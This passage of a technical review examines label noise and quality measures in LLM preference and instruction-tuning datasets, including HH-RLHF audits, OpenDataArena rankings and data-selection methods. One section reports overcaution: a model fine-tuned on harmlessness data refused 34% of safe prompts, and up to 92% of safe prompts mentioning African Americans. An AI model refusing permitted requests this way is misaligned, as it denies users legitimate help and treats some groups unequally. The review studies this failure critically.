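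The 63% agreement figure comes from a later check of about 320 examples. The researchers suspected the sample was unusually hard or poor, because their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The figure suggests the labels may be unreliable, but it is a poor basis for estimating an error rate.

#### The "harmless" replies

Anthropic collected its harmlessness data by asking workers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation then continued from that reply. The dataset therefore labels the reply the worker did not pick as "chosen". Bai and colleagues acknowledged that this design was good for exploring bad behaviour but probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

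Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, measured the result. They read a random 10% of the chosen replies in this part of the dataset, about 4,200 in all, and sorted them into three groups:

| Chosen reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Acceptable: the model refused, or explained the problem | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful: the model misunderstood, repeated the question or wrote nonsense | 44.5% |
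| Harmful: the model complied or expressed a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

One researcher judged each conversation, so the boundaries between groups are uncertain. The harmful replies in the "chosen" field are not label errors, because a worker can correctly pick the less harmful of two harmful replies, such as the vaguer of two explanations of how to steal a car.

That may be tolerable for a reward model, which learns only from the comparison. It matters more when fine-tuning directly on the chosen replies, which some preference-training recipes include as a step before training on the pairs.

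Chehbouni and colleagues followed such a recipe with three older models that had no extensive safety training. A version of GPT-2 trained only on the helpfulness data refused almost nothing. Trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its outputs, compared with 0.1% before, often in statements that it didn't understand. The software that counted refusals searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the apparent gain in safety probably came from confused replies being counted as refusals.

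Refusal rates also varied by group. The same model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Terms for some groups, such as "Muslim" and "Jewish", are more common in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data. A search for flipped labels wouldn't find this problem, because the choice of subjects would teach a model to associate those groups with refusal even if every label were right.

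#### Labels that reward models reject

To look for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged the gap between the chosen and rejected replies' scores across the ten models. In about 25% of pairs, the rejected reply scored higher on average, even though the models had been trained to score the chosen one higher.

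Some of these labels look plainly wrong. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the recorded choice was "That's a tough one" rather than a paragraph of sensible advice. In other pairs, the responses are almost equally good. For a user who wanted a running routine, the two responses were "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?", and the average gap between them was close to zero.

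The researchers then compared the labels in a separate validation set with GPT-4's verdicts:

| Group of 500 pairs | Agreement between label and GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Reward models most strongly supported the label | 95.6% |
| Reward models were undecided | 54.4% |
| Reward models most strongly opposed the label | 16.4% |

A reward model trained only on the most doubtful fifth of the data did worse than guessing. When the researchers flipped those labels, it did much better. GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set, so the improvement partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

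*RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar test with direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. The researchers flipped the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with their model's output. A model trained on the flipped labels improved more than one trained on the originals.

Neither experiment shows that 25% of the labels are wrong. Flipping a group of labels fixes more errors than it introduces if over half of the group was wrong, so the results would fit a true error rate of around 13%. Flipping also makes the data more uniform and easier to learn, which could improve results even where the original label was defensible.

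### UltraFeedback's scoring fault

For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated four answers to each prompt on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also critiqued each answer and gave it an overall score out of 10. To make preference pairs, developers labeled the answer with the highest overall score "chosen" and another "rejected".

In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted such pairs by score, read the ones at the top and found terrible answers with a perfect 10. GPT-4's written critiques of these answers were harsh, so the error was in the recorded scores rather than in GPT-4's assessment. Argilla found hundreds of cases and reported them to the dataset's makers, who later corrected the scores.

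Argilla also released its own version, which ranks answers by the average of the four separate ratings and ignores the overall score. A later cleaned release also removed the TruthfulQA prompts. Older copies with the faulty scores may still be in use, so users should check how the winning answers were chosen in their version of UltraFeedback. Sorting by score and reading the highest- and lowest-scored examples, as Argilla did, takes only minutes and is worth doing with any scored dataset.

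### The 2026 noise estimates

The most striking recent figures come from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, who estimated the noise in five preference datasets:

| Dataset | Judge | Items | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
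| UltraFeedback | Model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP (pairs of Reddit replies) | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

The percentages come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool that compares recorded labels with a model's predictions and flags an item when the model predicts a different label with high confidence. Nobody then read the flagged items to see which labels were wrong, so the percentages are shares of suspected errors.

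The definition of an item matters more. In their experiments on the three datasets with low estimates, Pan and colleagues labelled each answer individually as high or low, depending on whether its rating was above or below a cut-off. The estimates for those datasets presumably use the same labels. If so, UltraFeedback's 6.09% is the share of answers whose high or low label looked suspicious, and is a poor measure of how often the wrong answer was preferred.

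The researchers don't explain in the paper how they labelled HH-RLHF. They report 321,600 items, almost exactly twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, so they probably split each pair and labelled the chosen reply good and the rejected reply bad. An excellent reply that narrowly lost would then get a "bad" label, and a harmful reply that beat a worse one would get a "good" label. Cleanlab could flag both, even though the judge made no mistake. There must be many such cases, since Chehbouni and colleagues rated 44% of the chosen harmlessness replies as harmful.

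The 38.97% should therefore not be quoted as the share of HH-RLHF pairs with flipped labels. SHP's 47.77% supports this reading. It is close to the 50% expected by chance, which makes sense if a Reddit reply read alone reveals little about whether it was preferred to another.

#### Consistency and correctness

Datasets where judges rated each answer all have low estimates in the table. The divide between these and datasets where judges only picked a winner is larger than the divide between GPT-4 and human labels. HelpSteer's human labels have a lower estimate than UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, so the table is not good evidence that GPT-4 labels data more accurately than people do.

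Even if the counting method were the same, a low error estimate for model-labelled data might show only that the judge was consistent. If a judge always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better 70% of the time, three in ten of its labels are wrong. A model could still predict every label from length alone, so the tool would have no basis for flagging the wrong ones.

Noise detectors find labels that break a pattern. They could catch a fault like UltraFeedback's, where a few hundred terrible answers had top scores, but they can't catch a bias that runs consistently through the labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their training method, which assumes that clean labels are more consistent than noisy ones. Human crowds have the opposite problem, because people's different habits make their labels hard to predict even when most are reasonable.

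A better test of correctness is to compare the labels with something independent of the judge, such as verified answers to factual questions or the verdicts of experts who haven't seen the labels.

### Comparing datasets by the reward models they produce

Shen and colleagues proposed measures that don't require deciding which labels are right. They trained reward models on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of votes from LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. The base models ranged from 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

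#### Size

More data usually helped a reward model predict held-out labels from the same dataset. The gains were largest for PKU-SafeRLHF, between 2.4% and 4.7% for each doubling of the data. Models trained on HH-RLHF reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of the data.

On the separate RewardBench test, more data often left scores unchanged and sometimes lowered them. In one comparison, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF beat 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The researchers suggest that anyone who releases a preference dataset should report how much the whole set improves results over a tenth or a quarter of it.

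#### Injected flips

The researchers also swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept:

| Base model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
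| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues overstate the robustness of all four datasets when they call them "extremely noise invariant", because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If the Llama 2 model's best accuracy on HH-RLHF was 70%, for example, keeping 78.9% of it means 55%, barely better than guessing. A model that keeps 95% of a 75% accuracy loses much less, scoring 71%.

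The general resilience fits the earlier arithmetic. With 30% of labels flipped, a true 90% preference appears as 66%, so the majority still favours the right answer. As the researchers flipped more labels, the predicted probabilities moved towards 50%, as expected. This happened sooner for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena than for the other two datasets, which may mean their labels were noisier to begin with.

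However, random flips are the easiest kind of noise for reward models to tolerate, so the experiment doesn't show that they can tolerate a 30% error rate from judges who share a bias.

#### Difference between the answers

The last measure is how much the two answers in a pair differ, which the researchers measured by comparing the answers' embeddings. HH-RLHF has far more near-identical pairs than UltraFeedback, probably because its answers came from closely related models.

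The researchers found that training on contrasting pairs, rather than the same number of randomly chosen ones, often helped the smallest model but made little difference to those with a billion or more parameters. A low-contrast dataset is therefore not necessarily poor, though judges are more likely to disagree about its pairs.

### Newer ways to find and handle doubtful labels

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, score every answer with an independent method, such as measuring its similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. They then look at the average score of each prompt's answers and how widely those scores vary.

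Training on the third of UltraFeedback whose answers were good and close in quality sometimes worked better than training on the full dataset. One Llama model trained on that third had a win rate of 25.2% on a standard test, compared with 17.5% when trained on the full dataset. With a different training method, training on the full dataset worked slightly better. The third whose answers varied most usually gave the worst results, which is further evidence against choosing pairs only for their contrast.

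The same scores can flag suspicious labels. Lee and colleagues compare the recorded ratings with the independent scores by cosine similarity, and treat a low value as a warning. This works poorly when two answers have similar ratings. If the recorded ratings are 4 and 5 and the independent scores are 5 and 4, the order is reversed but the similarity is still about 0.98. Comparing the rankings directly is better for users who care about which answer won.

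A developer who finds a doubtful label can delete the pair, flip the label or give it less weight. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of cleaning methods, reports that deleting pairs worked better than flipping labels, and that smaller, cleaner datasets could outperform larger, noisier ones. The gains from flipping in HH-RLHF are consistent with this, because those experiments compared flipped labels with untouched ones. The benchmark had no correct labels to check against, so it evaluated each method by the quality of the resulting models.

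*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adjusts how it treats each label during training. It measures how much the model's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one has changed since training began. A large positive shift counts as evidence that the label is right, a large negative shift that it is flipped, and a small shift that the pair is close to a tie. The method reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages any strong preference, in proportion to the evidence.

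Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, the method won 60.5% of comparisons against ordinary direct preference optimisation, and the next-best alternative won 55.5%. A reward model judged most of these comparisons, and a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 also favoured the method.

The method's internal weights can't replace an audit. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of labels, the method put 26.5% of its weight on "flipped", and at 30% it put 47%. The weight rose with the share of flipped labels but was far above it in both cases. Errors already in the data may account for some of the excess, but they caution that the weights describe what is useful for training and don't establish which labels are wrong.

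### Mistakes or different values

All these methods treat a surprising label as a probable mistake, and some labels are clearly mistakes. A label that ranks "That's a tough one" above a page of study tips is wrong by any reasonable standard of helpfulness. Crowdworkers get tired, click the wrong button and trust web addresses they haven't opened. The gains from flipping suspicious labels are also easier to explain if many of those labels were wrong.

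Other disagreements remain even when annotators are more careful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. A cautious answer may suit a medical question and annoy someone making small talk.

*Safe RLHF* provides some of the best evidence that annotators disagree partly about which qualities matter most. Crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, but agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Some had apparently seen the same strengths and weaknesses but weighed them differently. Clearer questions may also have reduced confusion, and considerable disagreement still remained.

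Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains the same conflict. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness choices, and vice versa. Correct labels for one criterion can therefore appear flipped when checked against a model trained on the other. Helpfulness records make up about 73% of the dataset, so a noise detector run on all of it could flag valid harmlessness labels as errors.

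Data with several verdicts per pair is more informative. Cho and colleagues tried their method on one such dataset, MultiPref. The average weight on "tie" was 0.081 for pairs where the judges were unanimous, 0.090 where they were divided and 0.100 where most called a tie. The weight rose as expected, but only slightly, so software that uses only one label per pair predicts human disagreement only weakly.

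The clearest way to separate mistakes from differences in values is to have the same people label the same pairs twice. They will often change an answer they gave by mistake, but will repeat one that reflects their views. Each HH-RLHF record has only one verdict, so users can't run this test on the released data. They can run a small version on a new sample by having several colleagues label 100 pairs independently, then again a week later. If each colleague is consistent but they differ from one another, deleting the pairs they disagree on would remove a minority's preferences along with any errors, and the reward model would learn only the majority's preferences.

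## Scoring datasets and testing them by training models

Checking records for errors can rule out a dataset, but it doesn't rank fifty datasets that all look acceptable. To rank them, developers can score the records with software or another model and average the results for each dataset. They can also use train-and-test evaluation, which means fine-tuning models on the datasets and ranking the datasets by the models' benchmark scores. Scoring records takes much less compute, but its usefulness depends on whether the scores predict how well the fine-tuned models perform.

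### Scores for single records

The simplest scores come from rules. Software can count the tokens in an answer, measure how varied its vocabulary is, or look for repeated phrases. Anyone can reproduce these scores, but they don't show whether the answer is correct.

A reward model can score the answers, though it inherits the biases of its preference data. A general language model can also act as the judge, as ChatGPT did in the AlpaGasus experiment. *OpenDataArena* has a judge rate each prompt alone and then with its answer, on qualities such as clarity, completeness and correctness.

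Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) uses a model's predictions instead of its opinion. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts the text, token by token. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, describe the score as a ratio:

IFD = loss on the answer, given the prompt / loss on the answer alone

If the loss on an answer is 2.0 without the prompt and 1.2 with it, the IFD ratio is 0.6, so the prompt helped a lot. A ratio near 1 means the prompt barely helped. People who select data this way treat such records as difficult and therefore useful. But an answer pasted under the wrong prompt would also score near 1, so a high IFD can indicate a broken record instead of a difficult one.

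Developers usually score a whole dataset by averaging the scores of its records. The average ignores how the records relate to one another, so a million copies of one excellent answer would get an excellent score.

### How OpenDataArena tests a dataset

*OpenDataArena* is the largest public example of train-and-test evaluation. By December 2025 its team had covered more than 120 datasets in over 600 training runs. The procedure is:

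1. Convert the dataset to a common format and classify it by subject.
2. Fine-tune a base model on that dataset alone, going through it three times. The base models are Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.
3. Test the result on 22 benchmarks, which cover general knowledge and instruction-following, mathematics, programming, and reasoning.
4. Average the scores in each area and compare them with those of the untrained base model.

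The team describes the dataset as the only variable, but it lists two training recipes, one for ordinary data and one for long reasoning traces, which are answers that include pages of step-by-step working.

| Setting | Ordinary data | Long reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 4,096 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
| Sequences per update | 128 | 32 |
| Learning rate, Llama3.1 | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
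| Learning rate, Qwen2.5 | 0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| Learning rate, Qwen3 | None listed | 0.00005 |

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's weights. A separate recipe for long answers is sensible because a limit of 4,096 tokens would cut many of them off. But when a reasoning dataset beats an ordinary one on Qwen2.5, the tenfold difference in learning rate could explain part of the result.

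Some of the measured gains probably aren't new ability. *Closing the Data Loop* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same laboratory's follow-up, reports scores on ARC-C, a test of school science questions. The base Qwen2.5 model scored 36.6%, and after training on any of the five existing datasets with the best reasoning averages, it scored between 80.7% and 93.2%. One of the five has only 78,000 records, which are unlikely to teach a model that much science. More likely, the base model already knew many of the answers and learned to give them in a form that the grading software accepted.

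### Gain per thousand records

*OpenDataArena* also measures what it calls data efficiency:

efficiency = (score after fine-tuning − score of the base model) / number of records

Gao and colleagues' figures allow a comparison between LIMO, a set of 817 maths problems with worked solutions, and the mathematics part of AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled. The scores are averages across all subject areas, and the last column is in points per thousand records.

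| Dataset | Records | Base model | Before | After | Gain | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen2.5 | 46.0 | 54.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| AM-Thinking, maths | 558,000 | Qwen2.5 | 46.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 | 0.016 |
| LIMO | 817 | Qwen3 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| AM-Thinking, maths | 558,000 | Qwen3 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 13.9 | 0.025 |

On Qwen2.5, the two datasets produced almost the same gain, and LIMO was about 600 times as efficient as the other. On Qwen3, LIMO was still about 20 times as efficient, although it hardly improved the model. Efficiency is the gain divided by the dataset's size, so a tiny dataset scores high for almost any gain, and the figure is only useful alongside the gain itself.

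LIMO improved Qwen2.5 by 11.1 points in reasoning, 9.3 in general tasks and 7.8 in code, but by only 4.2 in mathematics, the subject LIMO covers. This fits the idea that the model mostly learned how to present its answers. On Qwen3, LIMO lowered the mathematics average from 51.2 to 46.0. *OpenDataArena* reports a similar drop on Llama3.1 and concludes that a larger dataset of moderate efficiency is the safer choice.

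The formula uses the number of records, but the compute needed for training depends on the number of tokens. Answers in OpenThoughts3 average more than 14,000 tokens, so training on a thousand of its records takes far more compute than training on a thousand of Dolly's.

### Which scores predicted the results

*OpenDataArena* then checked whether record-level scores predicted the training results. For each score, it ranked the datasets by their average score and by their benchmark results. It compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

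Answer length was the best predictor of results, with a correlation of 0.81 in mathematics and 0.40 across all subjects, though it was −0.29 in code. Scores for the prompt alone predicted results poorly, and some correlated negatively with them. Prompt clarity had a correlation of −0.51 in mathematics, and an estimate of how likely a prompt is to need step-by-step thinking had a correlation of 0.54 in code but −0.69 in mathematics. Ratings of the answer together with its prompt, such as correctness and completeness, consistently correlated positively with results.

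Older datasets tend to have weaker answers, and they also contain many short, easy problems that a judge would rate as perfectly clear. Clarity could just be a marker of that kind of dataset, so the clarity result is not a reason to write vaguer maths problems.

#### Long answers and strong teachers

Length is probably also a proxy for something else. The datasets with very long answers are mostly recent, with answers from strong reasoning models, while older datasets have shorter answers from weaker teachers. Qwen2.5 averaged around 35 after training on mathematics datasets released in 2023, below the base model's 39.8, and about 56 after training on those from the third quarter of 2025. Release date, teacher model and length all changed together over that period, so a correlation can't separate their effects.

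Among the best datasets, longer answers don't seem to help. Gao and colleagues compare the answer lengths of several and publish their scores on nine mathematics benchmarks. Three of them, from shortest answers to longest, are AM-Thinking's maths part, the team's own ODA-Math-460k, and OpenThoughts3. Qwen2.5 scored 62.8, 64.1 and 57.0 after training on them, so the dataset with by far the longest answers came last. However, the three also differ in their problems and teachers, and a clean test would keep both the same and vary only the length of the answers.

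The correctness of the answers matters separately. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 answers that a checking model had verified, the trained model averaged 77.0 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 75.0 for unverified answers.

*OpenDataArena* interprets the negative correlation for code as a preference for concise solutions. If the correlation covers mathematics datasets as well as programming ones, it may instead mostly reflect the harm from training on the wrong subject. Training Qwen2.5 on long mathematical solutions often damaged its programming. Its code average fell from 50.1 to 39.5 after training on AM-Thinking's maths part, and to 26.3 after training on MiroMind-M1-SFT, another mathematics dataset. OpenThoughts3, which includes programming problems, raised the average to 67.0 even though its answers are also very long.

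### Whether rankings carry over to a newer model

A leaderboard is most useful if its order also holds for the next base model. The *OpenDataArena* team ranked 23 datasets on both Qwen2.5 and its successor, Qwen3, and correlated the two rankings:

| Area | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.902 |
| Science | 0.354 |
| Code | 0.281 |
| General | −0.323 |
| Overall | 0.440 |

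In mathematics, a user could have chosen a dataset for Qwen3 from the Qwen2.5 results and done well. AM-Thinking's maths part ranked first on both models, OmniThought second and MiroMind-M1-SFT third. The Qwen2.5 ranking was little help for science, code and general tasks. With only 23 datasets, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation between about −0.41 and 0.41 in 95% of cases, so the correlations in those three areas are all compatible with no relationship.

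The team attributes the negative figure to saturation, meaning that Qwen3 had already learned what general instruction data teaches. That may be right, but the datasets whose rankings changed most between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 suggest that the learning rate could be the cause. Two datasets with answers of ordinary length fell in the general-task rankings: a set of maths answers from GPT-4o went from 1st to 20th, and an algebra set from the Tülu 3 project went from 3rd to 22nd. Several collections of long reasoning traces rose, such as AM-Thinking's code part (22nd to 4th) and Light-R1 (17th to 3rd). The only recipe listed for Qwen3 is the one for long reasoning traces. If the team used it for every dataset, those with ordinary-length answers had a learning rate ten times higher on Qwen3 than on Qwen2.5, which alone could have lowered their rankings.

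The team also limited its performance analysis to datasets that had reached the top 50 in an area. This excluded plainly bad datasets, which both models would have ranked low, so the remaining scores are closer together and chance has more influence on their order. On Qwen2.5, the five best existing datasets for general tasks all scored between 61.1 and 62.9. The gaps are much wider in mathematics, which helps explain the high correlation there.

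Restricting the group can even create a negative correlation. Suppose two rankings are unrelated, and the comparison includes only datasets in the top half of at least one. Datasets that did badly on both models drop out, and many of those left did well on one and badly on the other. The correlation among them is about −0.36. The team doesn't explain how it picked the 23, so it's unclear whether this is the reason for the −0.323.

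### The trouble with a single quality score

If a dataset can rank 1st for one model and 20th for its successor, its value depends on the base model as well as the data. It also depends on the subject and perhaps the training recipe.

In *DataPrep-Bench*, Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by fine-tuning several base models on a pool of public datasets and checking how well existing scores predicted the results in six fields, including mathematics, medicine, finance and law. The scores covered judged quality, difficulty, vocabulary and diversity. Each score either predicted results in only a few fields or was linked to better results for some fields and models and worse results for others.

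Their own measure did better. It ignores quality and asks how closely a dataset resembles a sample of data from the target field. The researchers convert both sets of records into embeddings and compute the maximum mean discrepancy, which in its standard form is

MMD² = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the sets have the same distribution, the three terms cancel and the result is zero. This measure had the strongest correlation with results in four of the six fields, and was the only one above 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine together. No measure worked well in finance or law. The pool deliberately includes datasets from outside each field, which makes the task easier for a measure of resemblance. It is useful to rule out a law dataset for algebra, but choosing between two algebra datasets requires finer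 distinctions.

*What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (2026) also reports that scores can predict results but that no single profile of a good dataset fits every case. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a judge's rating of how useful the data was to people correlated at −0.74 with performance on complex reasoning. In science, factual accuracy correlated at 1.0. Some of the paper's correlations are exactly 1.0, 0.6 or −0.4, as a ranking of about four datasets would produce. Four datasets would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, so single values from this study deserve little weight.

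### Tülu 3, SmolTalk and TuluTalk

Djuhera and colleagues used scores for individual records to build a dataset, then tested it by training models on it. They started from the Tülu 3 SFT mixture and SmolTalk. About 95% of Tülu 3's records are single exchanges, and over a third are mathematics. In SmolTalk, 70% of records are longer conversations, and there is much more editing and creative writing than in Tülu 3.

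Besides the Llama model's prompt ratings, which run from very poor to excellent, they used scores for the answers. For single exchanges, a reward model scored both the recorded answer and a reference model's new answer to the same prompt, and the difference between the two became the record's score. Generating new answers for whole conversations would have been impractical, so the Llama model rated those from 0 to 5.

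The researchers first tried keeping only excellent prompts with high-scoring answers. This left 80,000 records from samples of about 100,000 per dataset. A Llama 3.1 model trained on them did worse at following instructions and at programming than one trained on either sample. The filter had changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information made up 12% of the filtered set, compared with 25% of Tülu 3 and 20% of SmolTalk. The researchers then relaxed the thresholds to bring back 3,000 records from the depleted categories, and Llama solved about four more of HumanEval's 164 problems.

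Applied to the full datasets, the second recipe produced TuluTalk. The table gives averages over 14 benchmarks, first for the samples and then for the full datasets:

| Dataset | Full size | Llama 3.1 8B, sample | Llama 3.1 8B, full | SmolLM2 1.7B, sample | SmolLM2 1.7B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | 48.07 | 50.32 | 33.73 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 1.1 million | 48.88 | 51.38 | 34.32 | 35.49 |
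| TuluTalk | 808,000 | 48.55 | 51.62 | 34.19 | 35.89 |

TuluTalk has 14% fewer records than Tülu 3 and 27% fewer than SmolTalk, but models trained on it did at least as well as models trained on either. They also stayed ahead after a round of preference training. This supports the claim that developers can leave out a good deal of this data without harm.

The evidence that TuluTalk is better is weaker. Its lead over SmolTalk on Llama is 0.24 points, and a second training run with a different random seed could easily change a score by that much. Tülu 3 still had the best programming scores. The study also has no comparison with 808,000 records picked at random from the two datasets combined, so it can't show whether the ratings helped. Merging a maths-heavy dataset with a conversational one might have produced most of the benefit by itself.

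### Selection against random choice

A method for selecting good records should beat picking the same number at random. On small collections, many methods do. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that training on a selected 10% of a dataset usually gave better results than training on all of it, though the best selection method varied by test. On a chat benchmark, IFD beat DEITA, a pair of model-based scores for complexity and quality, but DEITA did better on difficult reasoning. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) describes a method that beat random choice when selecting about 8,000 examples for a particular target, although the gain was small when the candidate pool and the target came from the same dataset.

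Ivison and colleagues tested whether such methods still work at the scale developers use. They built a pool of 5.8 million records from the sources of Tülu 2, an earlier Allen Institute mixture. For each of seven benchmarks, they used each method to select 10,000 records, once from the full pool and once from a random sample of 200,000. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection.

| Method | Average, pool of 200,000 | Average, pool of 5.8 million |
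|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, equal shares per source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Highest IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 |
| Middling loss | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |

IFD and both loss-based methods did worse than random selection, and they got worse when they had more records to choose from. A likely reason is that selecting 10,000 records takes the top 5% of a pool of 200,000 but the top 0.2% of a pool of 5.8 million, and records with such extreme scores are more likely to be garbled or mismatched than unusually instructive.

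The average also hides a large difference between tasks. With the smaller pool, IFD scored 45.9 on AlpacaEval, a chat test, compared with 33.2 for balanced random choice. On SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test, IFD scored 57.9, compared with 80.6 for balanced random choice. A team that tested IFD only on chat would have missed how poorly it did on reading comprehension.

RDS+, the method that performed best, scores records by their relevance to a target task. The user supplies tens or hundreds of examples of the task. The model to be trained processes these examples and every record in the pool, and software compares its internal representations of them by cosine similarity. The software then cycles through the examples, each time selecting the most similar record still available. RDS+ also did best when the researchers selected a single dataset for all seven tasks, at sizes from 10,000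 to 2.5 million records. For large selections, it beat random choice by about two points on average while using less total computing power.

Liang and colleagues also got their best predictions from resemblance to a target. In both studies, the user has to know the target in advance. The examples in the main RDS+ experiments came from the same benchmarks as the test questions, though not from the test questions themselves, so a user whose real tasks are hard to sample may see a smaller benefit.

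In mathematics, difficulty can work well as a criterion. Gao and colleagues picked 100,000 problems in six ways, trained Qwen2.5 on each set, and averaged the scores on four benchmarks:

| Selection | Average |
|---|---|
| Problems that Qwen3-8B failed four times out of four | 44.7 |
| Highest complexity score | 39.2 |
| Even coverage of topics | 38.4 |
| Random | 37.2 |
| Score comparing the answer's probability with and without the prompt | 31.9 |
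| Highest estimated need for step-by-step thinking | 24.0 |

Two of the four benchmarks are different years of the AIME competition, with only 30 problems each, so the small leads of the complexity and coverage methods may be luck. The seven-point lead from selecting problems that a model fails is less likely to be luck, but this method also selects problems with wrong recorded answers, as the earlier arithmetic showed. For their final dataset, the researchers therefore kept a failed problem only if a stronger model reached the recorded answer at least once in five attempts, which removed 44% of the failed problems.

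Gao and colleagues also built general mixtures of 500,000 records from the 20 best datasets on their leaderboard. A plain average of five record scores, including DEITA's and IFD, gave a mixture that scored 58.1, and adjusting the weights raised this to 60.9. A third mixture, built from datasets that led the leaderboard in particular subjects, scored 65.6, and a version with 101,000 records scored 61.0. They conclude that leaderboard results are a better guide than record scores. But they chose the third mixture's datasets by their results on largely the same benchmarks as the final test, which gave that mixture an advantage. The comparison also has no random mixture from the same 20 datasets.

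Random choice did well in another of their experiments. They sorted records into clusters by meaning, then took either the longest records or random ones from each cluster. The longest records worked better with a budget of 100,000 records, but results improved more with random ones as the budget grew. The researchers think a large selection of long, hard records becomes repetitive.

### Objections to judging data by training

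**Fixed settings may favour some datasets.** With three passes over the data and 32 sequences per update, LIMO's 817 records allow at most 77 updates, while AM-Thinking's maths part allows up to 52,000. A developer with only 817 records could easily train for more passes, and might get a better model. Fixed settings can be defended on the grounds that if each dataset's makers tuned their own training, the ranking would partly measure how hard they had tried. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed settings to find a few finalists, then try several learning rates and numbers of passes on each.

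**The benchmarks leave out safety and style.** *OpenDataArena* tests models mostly on questions with checkable answers, so a dataset could top its leaderboard even if models trained on it are rude, long-winded or willing to help with crimes. The team plans separate tracks for safety and preference data.

Other evaluations do cover conversation. Li and colleagues compared open datasets, including their own Infinity-Instruct, on three chat tests in which a model judges the answers. Overall scores ranged from 19.5 for LMSYS-Chat-1M to 51.6 for Infinity-Instruct, with OpenHermes-2.5 at 34.1 and Magpie-Pro at 44.2. Gaps this large are unlikely to be noise, but model judges have the biases for length and style described in the previous section.

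Adding more benchmarks helps only up to a point. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that a data mixture that raises scores on one benchmark often lowers them on others meant to measure the same ability. A gain on one commonsense test is therefore weak evidence of better common sense. Users still need some test prompts from their own application.

**Some test questions are in the training data.** Several datasets contain questions from Omni-MATH or LiveCodeBench, which both count towards the leaderboard. Gao and colleagues removed matching records from their own datasets and added tests from competitions held in 2025. AM-Thinking's maths part ranked highest in their comparison, apart from their own datasets. It also beat the other existing datasets on most of the 2025 tests, so leaked questions probably don't explain its rank. Adding newer tests only helps temporarily, because the 2025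 problems can end up in later training datasets too.

**Training is expensive.** Each *OpenDataArena* run used eight A100 graphics processors, and few users could repeat hundreds of these runs. Even researchers limit the scale of their tests. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes 48 main runs, each with one random seed and a tenth of the training data, and acknowledges that several seeds would have given stronger evidence.

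The strongest argument for testing a dataset by training a model on it is that training can reveal harm that record scores miss. When Liang and colleagues added newly generated data for a particular field to Dolly, the resulting model often did worse in that field than one trained on Dolly alone. This happened with several ways of generating the data and with both base models. The same experiment produced a gain of nearly 20 points in finance, and a user would have had trouble telling the good additions from the bad by reading them.

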